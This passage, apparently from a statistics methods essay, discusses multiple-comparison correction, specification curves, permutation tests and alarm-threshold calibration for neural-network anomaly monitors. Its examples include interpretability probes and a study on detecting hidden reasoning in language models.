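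A similar fix might work for rare co-activations. Myllyaho and colleagues already adapted their activation thresholds to each network. If they had also defined rare pairs as, say, the rarest 1% of pairs in each network, the rarity threshold would have been more comparable between a large CNN and a small perceptron.

### Specification curves and the joint test

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, working paper 2015, final version 2020) proposes a similar method and adds a significance test for the whole set of analyses. The set includes only analyses that fit the theory, are likely to be statistically valid, and do not duplicate one another. For instance, transforming a variable with log(x+1) and again with log(x+1.1) would be redundant.

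By that standard, the 2022 grid arguably has six settings per network rather than nine, because activation thresholds of zero and the 1st percentile can give very similar results. In CNN-ankle boot at the 5% rarity threshold, moving from the first to the second changes the mean count for correct images by only 2%.

Simonsohn and colleagues sort the estimates from smallest to largest and plot them as a curve, with marks under each point to show which choices produced it. One of their examples is a study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. Feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 of them, but only 37 gave a significant result.

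The joint test measures how surprising the whole curve would be if names had no effect. All 1,728 analyses use the same hurricanes, so no simple formula gives the answer. Simonsohn and colleagues instead shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between name and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. They ran all 1,728 analyses on each of 500 shuffled datasets. In 425 of these datasets, at least 37 analyses were significant, so the joint p-value is 425/500, or 0.85. By this measure, the real data provide no evidence of an effect.

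The same test would take little computation on a monitor, because the network would not have to be run again. A researcher would keep each image's nine counts together to preserve the overlap between settings, shuffle the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "untrained" among the 10,000 images, and repeat the nine tests on each shuffle. Myllyaho and colleagues did not do this, but their results allow a rough prediction. If the smallest of the nine p-values served as the summary, every network would pass, because each has at least one p-value below 0.001 and correcting for the search over nine settings can raise that value at most ninefold.

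Passing the label-shuffling test would show only that the groups differ in the network under study, not that a second network trained from a different random seed would behave the same way. Some specialists also doubt the test in general. The developers of an R package for specification curves write in their documentation on R-universe that they long delayed adding it because they found it unclear when such joint inference is appropriate.

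### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied the method to circuit discovery, in which researchers search a neural network for a small set of connections that explains some behaviour. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and circuits are one possible source of evidence. Mahale argues that such evidence is worth filing only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion.

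The network was GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections that a circuit could include. The behaviour was completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with the right name. Before the main run, Mahale registered a grid of options for seven choices, including the search objective, the way of switching connections off, the evaluation metric and the cut-off for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation.

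One search objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 yielded no circuit. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the computation happens (early, middle or late layers) and how spread out it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Mahale measured disagreement with a flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If N analyses produce statement c a total of n_c times, then

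flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that there was a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that there was a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Even under the most lenient standard, Mahale had required one statement to come from at least 80% of the analyses. Holding the evaluation metric fixed, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%.

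The comparison with random circuits shows how a summary of a large grid can mislead. Over the whole grid, random circuits with the same mix of sizes had a flip rate of 67.7%, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. But the result also varies with size:

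| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network, so the program always produces the same statement for it. Its perfect stability is an artefact of how the program words its statements. The equal-size average mostly describes the smallest circuits. The group sizes that Mahale gives imply that 10-connection circuits account for just over half of the equal-size pairs and about 87% of the flips. The discovered circuits carry information, as Mahale concludes, but the clearest evidence comes from circuits of up to 200 connections. The study also covers only one model and one task.

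Summarising a threshold sweep carries the same risk. In CNN-ankle boot, counts at the 5% rarity threshold are about 600 times those at 0.1%, so an average of the raw gaps across settings would almost entirely reflect the 5% threshold. Full reporting has to include the individual cells, because an average over them can even give the wrong direction for the gap.

### Disclosure without correction

Some advocates of disclosure think that researchers who show all their results need not correct their p-values for the number of tests. Mao (2026) took this position in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, a study of how language models react when a software tool fails. Mao made the tool fail at rates from 1 in 5 calls to 1 in 10,000, and measured the length of three small models' explanations and the confidence the models reported. The paper contains 18 uncorrected significance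 tests at the 0.05 level.

Mao's defence is that each result already comes with its effect size, its standard error and, where relevant, a note on what would make it confirmatory. Mao believes a mechanical correction would not make the paper more honest, and that readers should instead treat every p-value as exploratory. Mao also discloses repeating two tests on a larger dataset because the first p-values, 0.061 and 0.122, were inconclusive. The new values were 0.375 and 0.584.

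The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made a broader case against correction in a 1990 article, *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. Correction reduces false positives, but it also makes researchers miss more effects that exist. Rothman also objected to the assumption behind routine correction that chance is the default explanation for what researchers observe. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

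The statistician Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the 2016 multiverse paper, raised a different objection with Eric Loken in a 2014 article quoted in *For Statistical Transparency* (2016). They argued that multiple comparisons are a problem even when researchers run only one analysis, because the researchers might have made other choices if the data had looked different. If so, nobody knows how many tests to correct for. For example, the nine settings in the 2022 grid leave out other choices Myllyaho and colleagues could have made, such as reading the convolutional layers before pooling or setting a separate activation threshold for each layer.

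Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman add in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that correction directs effort towards obtaining a "correct" p-value and away from more useful scientific goals. A multiverse analysis doesn't require a record of which tests the researchers ran or a guess about which they might have run. Rohrer and her colleagues see it as a step towards a multilevel model, which estimates many related effects together.

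Mao's data illustrate both sides of the dispute. In an early dataset of 120 failures, telling a model directly that the tool had failed appeared to shorten its explanation by 5.15 words, with a p-value of 0.0095. When Mao enlarged the dataset to 210 failures, the estimate shrank to 3.71 words and the p-value rose to 0.109, so Mao withdrew the claim. A Bonferroni correction for 18 tests would have required a p-value below 0.0028 and ruled out the claim from the start. But the larger dataset still showed shorter explanations, so the effect may be real. If it is, the correction would have led Mao to miss a real effect, which is the kind of error Rothman warned about.

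Gelman's argument is of limited help to the 2022 experiment. He objects to corrected p-values because he objects to using statistical significance to decide which results count. Myllyaho and colleagues use it that way when they choose which differences to describe in detail. A researcher who relies on a cut-off like this still has to consider how often chance alone would produce a p-value below it.

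### How much agreement is worth

Trusting what holds across settings makes sense only if agreement between settings is informative, and it may not be when every setting uses the same inputs. Simonsohn and colleagues give an example from a field experiment in which researchers sent fictitious CVs to employers. In all 90 reasonable analyses, applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks, yet the joint test on the direction of the effect gave a p-value of only 0.125. Because that test counts ties as half, all 90 analyses must have agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets, where shuffling had removed any effect of the names. If the analyses had been independent, such agreement would almost never occur by chance.

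The finding is solid. Of the 90 analyses, 85 were significant, and the joint p-value for that count was below 0.002. The evidence comes from the size of the effect relative to chance variation. The effect also had the same direction in every analysis, but this adds little.

In the 2022 experiment, untrained images have a higher mean count than correct ones in all 28 settings with published means. In the extreme case where all settings on a network always agree, these amount to only four independent results, one per network. If there were no real difference, all four would favor untrained images by chance one time in 16. Even four overstates the number of independent results, because the networks share their test images and three of them leave out the same class. The low p-values for some of these gaps are much better evidence than the number of settings that agree.

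Rohrer and colleagues describe a related error, the "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the result most analyses give is most likely to be true. But the number of settings that agree depends partly on how many similar settings the researchers included.

Full reporting is still useful because the joint test already allows for the overlap between settings, and a disagreement between them is informative even if agreement is not. To make agreement more convincing, researchers need more trained networks and more missing classes. Testing more thresholds on the same four networks would add little.

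### Significant somewhere, or the same everywhere

Two rules for judging a finding across a grid of settings are easy to confuse. One requires the finding to be significant at one or more settings, and the other requires it to point the same way at every setting. Adding settings makes the first rule easier to satisfy and the second harder, so a researcher can meet the first by enlarging the grid and the second by trimming it.

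Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that rare co-activations deserve further study because at least some combinations of thresholds gave significant differences in every network. For untrained images, they add the stronger claim that correctly classified images never had the higher mean. For CNN-shirt at the 10th percentile, they state that the averages were also higher at the two rarity thresholds that failed the first test, but they give no figures.

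For misclassified images, Myllyaho and colleagues combine the two rules, noting that these images had more rare co-activations than correctly classified ones in every statistically significant case. Misclassified images have the higher mean in 25 of the 28 settings. The exceptions are CNN-shirt at the 5% rarity threshold with the two lower activation thresholds, and the perceptron at the 10th percentile. None of these three differences is significant, so counting only significant cases leaves them out and makes the pattern look unanimous. The researchers do acknowledge that the direction is "not a given" where the difference is not significant.

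A strong argument for full reporting is that it makes this kind of check possible, but it leaves open which rule readers should apply. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers register the whole set of analyses in advance. Researchers could register the rule too.

### The grid is also a choice

Someone has to decide which settings are defensible, and people choose differently. Rohrer and colleagues recall a dispute over technology use and adolescent well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any link was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, reanalyzed the same datasets, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls.

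The narrow range of activation thresholds in the 2022 grid raises the same concern, because a researcher could make almost any result look robust by choosing settings that barely differ.

Steegen and colleagues accept that the list is subjective but consider a single arbitrary analysis much more misleading. Simonsohn and colleagues add that it is harder to manipulate a whole family of analyses unnoticed than to pick one. Critics can also see the grid and point out what is missing, as with the activation thresholds. Mahale's rule of taking every option from a published implementation further limits the researcher's freedom, but it excludes defensible methods that the implementation lacks.

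A harder problem is that two settings may not measure the same thing. Rohrer and colleagues cite Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, who warn against pooling analyses that differ in what they measure or how precisely they measure it. A rarity threshold of 5% picks out unusual pairs of units, while 0.1% picks out pairs that almost never fired together in training. A network as small as the perceptron may have few or no such pairs, so its failure at 0.1% need not count against rare co-activations in general.

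For an engineer, each setting is a separate monitor, and only one will go into the product. Results for every setting can show that a signal exists and which thresholds look promising. But if the engineer picks the setting with the best score, that score will tend to overstate how well the monitor works, so measuring its performance requires new data.

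## The case for correcting for the number of settings tried

A published grid of p-values shows readers every setting, but not how many of the small p-values would have appeared by chance. Researchers who favor correction therefore require smaller p-values for significance when a study tries more settings.

### How quickly false positives add up

Suppose a monitor's scores carry no information, and a researcher tests them at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no significant difference, so the chance that nine independent tests are all correct is 0.95^9, or 63%. The chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, is therefore 37%. For 36 independent tests, the number in the 2022 co-activation experiment, it is 84%.

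The true figures are lower because the nine settings on a network are tested on the same images and their counts overlap. If the unfamiliar images happen to get slightly high counts at one setting, they will probably get them at neighbouring settings too. False positives therefore cluster in fewer sweeps, although their average number is still 0.45 per nine tests.

How much this helps depends on the strength of the correlation. For nine two-sided tests whose statistics follow bell curves and are all equally correlated, the chances are:

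| Correlation between any two settings | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the risk is more than twice the nominal 5%. The tables of Myllyaho and colleagues don't give the correlations between settings, so the inflation in their grid could be anywhere in this range. The inflation is probably small for the perceptron, because a setting where every image scores zero cannot produce a false positive.

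### "Optimal" cut-points in medicine

Cancer researchers faced the same problem with tumour markers, substances whose level in a patient may predict survival. In a common but misleading analysis, a researcher tries each observed level as a cut-point, compares the survival of patients above and below it, and reports the cut-point with the smallest p-value as "optimal". Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned against this method in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*.

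Choosing the cut-point with the smallest p-value was still common four years later. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, put the false-positive rate of this practice at about 40% instead of 5%. Ten independent tests would have the same chance of producing at least one false positive, even though neighbouring cut-points may move only one patient between groups. A minimum p-value of 0.002 is about as strong evidence as an ordinary p-value of 0.05. Altman also corrected some published results. In one breast cancer study, the p-values for two markers rose from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06.

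The theory behind such corrections is older. In 1982, Miller and Siegmund studied the case where a researcher picks the cut-point that maximises the chi-square statistic, a standard measure of how strongly two groupings are associated. They calculated the true significance levels for large samples and published tables of corrected critical values. In *Maximally Selected Rank Statistics* (1992), Lausen and Schumacher developed a version for rank-based tests.

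This work leads to a convenient approximation. If z is the bell-curve value that corresponds to the smallest p-value, then

corrected p ≈ φ(z)(z − 1/z) ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and ε is the smallest share of patients that a cut-point may leave in either group. For a smallest p-value of 0.0028 and an ε of 10%, z is 2.99 and the formula gives 0.06, which matches Altman's figure. *PrognoScan* describes a database that searches for the best cut-point for any chosen gene, with the same 10% limit, and then corrects the p-value for the search.

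A study of brain cancer shows how much the correction can matter. An earlier paper had linked the gene TMEM164 to survival after dividing patients at an unspecified threshold. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (Donnini, Bellan and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best threshold in each of three groups of patients. In one group, patients above the threshold died at 1.83 times the rate of those below it, with a p-value of 0.0041. Correcting for the search raised the p-value to 0.094. In another group it rose from 0.0295 to 0.498. In the third, the best threshold made high gene activity look protective, and the p-value rose from 0.0825 to 0.700. When the researchers analysed gene activity as a continuous quantity, they found no significant association with survival in any group.

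Choosing the best cut-point also exaggerates the effect, and correcting the p-value does not fix this. Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross validation*, found that using the best cut-point overestimated the relative risk by about 10%.

For a monitor, the formula above applies to a search over alarm thresholds, because each one divides the same list of scores at a different point. It doesn't apply to a search over activation or rarity thresholds, because changing those changes the scores.

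### Tests that nobody ran

Gelman and Loken call the hidden comparisons behind a single test the "garden of forking paths," after a story by Jorge Luis Borges.

Suppose a researcher plots the counts for correct and untrained images at all nine settings, sees the widest gap at a rarity threshold of 1%, and tests only that setting. If the plots reliably show which setting would give the smallest p-value, the false-positive rate is the same as if the researcher had run all nine tests and kept the best result. This is true even though the paper will contain a single p-value and the researcher can truthfully say that nobody went looking for a significant one.

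The correction should count every setting the researcher was prepared to choose from. Gelman and Loken object that nobody knows this number. Their objection is weaker when a researcher fixes a grid of settings before seeing any results and tests all of it, although the count still omits choices made outside the grid.

### Three standard corrections

Bonferroni's method is the simplest correction. With m tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m, which is equivalent to multiplying each p-value by m and comparing it with 0.05. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the method keeps it at or below 5% however the tests are correlated. If they are strongly correlated, the method is stricter than necessary.

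Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never yields fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. The p-values before it are significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher again sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. All results up to that rank count as significant, even those with p-values above their own limits.

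Myllyaho and colleagues applied none of these methods across settings. The corrected results below are new calculations from their printed Kruskal–Wallis p-values, the ones for any difference among correct, incorrect and untrained images. CNN-shirt, the network trained without shirts, shows how the methods differ:

| Activation threshold | Rarity threshold | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
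|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1% | <0.001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 1st percentile | 0.1% | <0.001 | 0.0056 | 0.0063 | 0.0111 |
| 10th percentile | 0.1% | <0.001 | 0.0056 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| Zero | 5% | 0.002 | 0.0056 | 0.0083 | 0.0222 |
| Zero | 1% | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| 1st percentile | 5% | 0.009 | 0.0056 | 0.0125 | 0.0333 |
| 1st percentile | 1% | 0.016 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | 0.0389 |
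| 10th percentile | 1% | 0.14 | 0.0056 | 0.0250 | 0.0444 |
| 10th percentile | 5% | 0.236 | 0.0056 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The order of the first three rows is arbitrary because the paper doesn't give their exact p-values. Seven of the nine settings are significant without correction. Five remain significant after Bonferroni correction, and all seven do after Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The same calculation for every network, and for all 36 tests together, gives:

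| Tests corrected together | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ankle boot (9) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 (9) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| CNN-shirt (9) | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| MLP-ankle boot (9) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All networks (36) | 28 | 23 | 24 | 28 |

The Bonferroni limit for all 36 tests is 0.0014. The four CNN-shirt settings with p-values between 0.002 and 0.016 fail to meet it, as does the perceptron result with p = 0.014. Of these five, only the one with p = 0.002 passes under the Holm correction. Rounding in the printed p-values cannot change these counts.

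Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all 28 results, but this is weak support for the borderline ones. The 18 tests on the two ankle-boot CNNs all have tiny p-values, which moves the weaker results to ranks with a more lenient limit. CNN-shirt's p-value of 0.016, for example, ranks 28th of 36, where the limit is 0.039. A researcher could help a doubtful result pass by adding tests that are certain to succeed.

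The method's guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. This assumption is plausible for overlapping settings, but nobody has shown that it holds for this grid. A stricter version allows any dependence by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/36, or about 4.17. With this version, 25 results remain significant, or 26 if the p-value printed as 0.009 was slightly lower before rounding.

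Whether to correct over the nine tests within each network or all 36 depends on the claim. The claim that rare co-activations work in at least one network at some setting could be supported by a chance result in any of the 36 tests. Myllyaho and colleagues make the stronger claim that every network had at least one significant setting. A chance result in one network would not be enough to support that, so the claim needs correcting only within each network, and it easily holds after that.

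### Which group differences survive

For a monitor, the important comparisons are between correct and untrained images and between correct and incorrect ones. Multiplying those p-values by nine, on top of the original correction for three pairs of groups, gives these counts, which are also new calculations:

| Network | Correct vs untrained, before | After | Correct vs incorrect, before | After |
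|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ankle boot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| CNN-shirt | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP-ankle boot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **27** | **22** | **16** | **14** |

The correction barely affects the ankle-boot networks, but in CNN-shirt it removes five of the seven significant differences between correct and untrained images. The two that remain significant both use a rarity threshold of 0.1%, with the activation threshold at the 1st or 10th percentile.

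However, CNN-shirt's result depends on the p-values that the paper appears to have swapped at an activation threshold of zero. If they are exchanged, four settings remain significant instead of two: all three with a rarity threshold of 0.1%, and the one with an activation threshold of zero and a rarity threshold of 5%. Under Holm's method, two settings remain significant with the values as printed and six with them exchanged.

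The evidence that rare co-activations reveal unfamiliar shirts is therefore real, but it comes mostly from the strictest rarity threshold. At that threshold, at least half of the shirts have a count of zero, so the settings with the best statistical support are poor choices for flagging single images.

### Shuffling labels to calibrate the best result

Bonferroni and Holm ignore the correlation between settings. A permutation test of the maximum statistic takes it into account. Like the joint test for specification curves, it shuffles labels, but it judges each setting separately. To compare correct and untrained images across the nine settings on one network, a researcher would proceed as follows:

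1. At each setting, calculate a standardised difference between the groups, such as the difference in average rank divided by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the labels "correct" and "untrained" among the images in those two groups, keeping each image's nine counts together.
3. Recalculate all nine standardised differences and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
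5. For each setting, count the shuffles whose largest difference was at least as big as the real difference at that setting. Add one to this count and divide by 10,000.

The result is a p-value corrected for the search over nine settings. Without standardisation, the maximum would almost always come from the 5% rarity threshold, where the counts are largest, and a real difference at 0.1% would have little chance of being detected.

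Each shuffle keeps an image's counts together, so two settings that rank the images almost identically still do so after shuffling, and the second adds almost nothing to the maximum. If the two settings are unrelated, each shuffle has two separate chances to produce a large value. The researcher therefore doesn't have to estimate the correlations between settings or decide how many of the nine tests are really different.

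If every pair of the nine settings had a correlation of 0.9, a correction that accounts for correlation would require an ordinary p-value below about 0.018 for a single setting to be significant, compared with 0.0056 under Bonferroni. If the settings were independent, the two methods would give almost the same limit.

Readers can't run the test from the paper because it requires the nine counts for each image, which the 2022 tables don't contain. The same procedure would work with a much finer grid, and a researcher could add the alarm threshold to the search as long as every shuffle repeated the full search.

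### Scan statistics on activations

Some monitors search over thresholds as part of how they work. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) looked for false statements by scanning a language model's activations for groups of sentences and units that looked unusual together. They needed a reference set of true sentences but no labelled examples of false ones.

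The method first replaces each activation with an empirical p-value based on the reference set. If B reference sentences are available, the p-value for an unusually high activation is

(1 + number of reference activations at least as high) / (1 + B).

For a group of sentences and units containing N such p-values, it then counts how many are below a level α. If the activations were normal, the expected number would be Nα. The score is the distance from that number in standard deviations:

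score = |count − Nα| / √(Nα(1 − α)).

Suppose a group has 1,000 p-values, of which 80 are below 0.05. The expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.9, so the score is 4.4. If 120 are below 0.10, compared with an expected 100, the score at that level is only 2.1. Rateike and colleagues tried ten levels of α, from 0.05 to 0.5, and kept the highest score. They also searched for the highest-scoring group of sentences and units, using an algorithm that avoids checking every possible group.

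A score of 4.4 would be strong evidence of an anomaly if the group and level had been chosen in advance, but it may be ordinary as the best score from a search over many groups and ten levels. To find out, an engineer can repeat the whole search on many batches of sentences known to be normal and record the best score from each. A new batch then counts as anomalous only if its best score exceeds, say, 95% of those. The logic is the same as in the permutation test, with normal batches in place of shuffled labels.

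Rateike and colleagues evaluated the search with known labels, in test sets of 800 sentences about cities, 10% of them false. They combined scans for unusually high and unusually low activations. In layer 24 of OPT, a language model from Facebook, 69% of the sentences the combined scan picked out were false, on average, and it found 42% of all false sentences. In the last layer of BERT, an older and smaller model, it picked out about 70% of the sentences, and only 6.5% of those were false, compared with the 10% expected from random picking. The search looks for the most anomalous group whether or not the activations contain a useful signal, so finding such a group is not by itself evidence of a useful signal.

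### Correction in interpretability research

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks needs stronger statistical checks. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

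The paper reproduces this kind of error in an untrained BERT model with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 film reviews and tested many summaries of its activations for correlation with whether each review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The paper calls this the easy case because such weak correlations would not be expected to survive Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

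Correcting for the number of settings tried does not help in a harder case. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise positive reviews from the activations of a normally trained BERT. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the same analysis run on 100 copies of the model with random weights. The activations did contain sentiment information, but much of it was available even without training, so finding it did not show that the trained model had learned to represent sentiment.

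Rare co-activations could have a similar problem. Myllyaho and colleagues attribute the high counts for unfamiliar images to groups of units that specialise during training. If a network with random weights also had more rare co-activations for ankle boots than for other clothes, a simpler explanation would be that ankle boots look different. The count might still be useful for detecting drift, but not because of training. Testing this would only require repeating the counts on untrained copies of the four networks.

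When researchers test hundreds of units, they often prefer to control the false discovery rate, because they can tolerate a few false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but no link of its own to the outcome. A classifier then takes both originals and copies as inputs. If a feature is useless, its copy is as likely as the original to receive the larger weight. Counting the copies that clearly outweigh their originals therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features clearly outweigh their copies by luck.

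Enkhbayar applied this to features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The study kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and targeted a false discovery rate of 10%. The procedure selected 129 of these. To meet the target, at most 11 features could have scored below their copies by at least the margin required for selection.

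The guarantee of a 10% false discovery rate applies to the average over repetitions of the procedure, so it doesn't ensure that at most 10% of these 129 features are false positives, as Enkhbayar writes. The guarantee also depends on how well the copies imitate the original features. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-curve model, but sparse features are often zero, and one of the ten top-ranked features was active on only 5% of inputs. The 383 features that weren't selected aren't necessarily noise, since some may have a real but weak link to the outcome.

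Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) used Holm's method on a smaller set of tests in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*. They scored whether a model given an ordinary question behaves more as it does when told to reason step by step (a positive score) or when told to answer immediately. They tested two models on four question sets with two software setups, which gave 16 scores.

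Seven scores were significantly positive before correction, and six remained so under both Holm's method and Benjamini–Hochberg. The seventh had a p-value of 0.046, which Holm's method raised to 0.46. It came from single-step arithmetic, a control task included because it should not require hidden reasoning. A positive score there would have suggested that the measure was picking up something other than hidden reasoning.

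Correction therefore helped the researchers here, because it made a control result that cast doubt on their method non-significant. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result does not show that the control scores are practically zero. A significant result in a control test is a warning, so the uncorrected p-value is the more cautious one to use for these tests.

They also grouped their tests by the claims those tests supported. The 16 main scores formed one family, and 24 checks that each left out one ingredient of the score formed another. All 24 checks remained significant after Holm's correction. They then recalculated the score with all 63 possible combinations of its six ingredients. On the main set of maths problems, between 84% and 91% of combinations were significant before correction and between 65% and 84% after Holm's correction, depending on the model and software.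 Researchers who sweep thresholds could likewise report the percentage of thresholds that are significant before and after correction.

Some studies that test many layers also use correction. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five language models to list animals. They compared the activations when a model stayed within a category, such as sea animals, with those when it switched to another, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the layer-by-layer comparisons. Neighbouring layers have related activations, much as neighbouring settings in a sweep have related counts.

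### What correction cannot repair

A trivial difference can still be significant after correction, because the AUROC needed for significance depends more on the number of images than on the number of tests. With 8,609 correct and 1,000 untrained images, as in CNN-shirt, an AUROC of 0.519 is enough for significance at the 0.05 level if there are no ties. Bonferroni correction for all 36 tests raises the requirement only to 0.531, and a monitor with that AUROC would still be nearly useless for judging a single image.

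Correcting for the number of tests also does not change what each test measures. Singh and colleagues point this out about their own work, in which the models gave a fixed answer to each question. Their p-values therefore reflect variation between questions, not variation in the models' behavior, with or without correction.

The 2022 experiment has the same limitation because it used a single random seed for training. The seed typically determines a network's initial weights, among other things, so another seed could produce different groups of units and different co-activation rates. A p-value below 0.001 suggests that a difference would persist with new images of the same kinds, but not that it would appear in a newly trained network.

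To answer that question, researchers would have to treat networks, not images, as the units of analysis. They could train several networks with different seeds, calculate one AUROC for each at a given setting, and test whether the values are consistently above 0.5. If they considered only the direction of each result, five networks that all agreed would give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, and six would give 0.031. After a Bonferroni correction for nine settings, they would need at least nine networks that all agreed to reach significance at the 0.05 level. If every network had the same class missing, the result would still apply only to that class.

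## The case for fixing the threshold before the test

Researchers need a correction when they use the same data to choose a threshold and to judge it. The alternative is to make every choice on one part of the data, fix those choices, and run a single test on the rest. That test estimates how many false alarms the deployed monitor will raise and how many problems it will catch, which is mainly what an engineer needs to know.

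The procedure has four steps:

1. Try any number of activation and rarity thresholds on development data, and choose one setting.
2. Declare a false-alarm budget, such as 5% of harmless inputs.
3. Score a separate set of harmless inputs, the calibration data, and use the scores to find an alarm threshold that keeps to the budget.
4. Lock the setting and the alarm threshold, run the test data through the monitor once, and report the false-alarm and detection rates.

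The search in step 1 needs no correction because the test data play no part in it.

Google DeepMind followed a similar procedure for its probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the researchers chose each probe's threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms. This method does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. The researchers drew the validation and test sets from different distributions, with no prompts in common, so that nobody could tune a threshold to the test distribution. The findings informed probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

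### Preregistration without calibration

Preregistration commits researchers to an analysis before they see the results, but they can preregister a threshold without knowing how often it will cause false alarms. Suppose researchers had registered an alarm threshold of 50 rare co-activations, with a rarity threshold of 1%, before running the 2022 co-activation experiment. Nobody could have accused them of choosing 50 because it worked. But in CNN-shirt, with the activation threshold at the 1st percentile, the median count for correctly classified images is 52, so the monitor would have flagged at least half of those images.

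To calibrate a threshold, researchers fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and then use the scores of harmless inputs to find the threshold that gives that rate. They can also register the calibration rule in advance, which combines the benefits of calibration with those of committing before the test.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fixed the criteria for a failed monitor before the full experiment, such as a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05. These criteria constrain the analysis but don't set an alarm threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* calibrated each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. It also separately registered 107 predictions and published their outcomes, including the failures.

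*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) is an intermediate case. Deng developed a method on one set of factory images, then fixed the protocol for a second set before looking at the results on that set. Deng describes the second part as an independent evaluation but not as preregistration of the whole study.

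### Turning a budget into a threshold

Choosing the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the calibration scores exceed is an obvious but unreliable way to meet a 5% false-alarm budget. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, with half the cases harmless, and chose a threshold this way on each dataset. The true false-alarm rate was within 5% in only about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data and averages the results, did no better.

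Their solution uses order statistics, meaning the scores ranked by size. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the same idea to activation monitors. An engineer sorts the scores of m independent harmless cases from highest to lowest and uses the r-th highest as the alarm threshold. The monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above that threshold.

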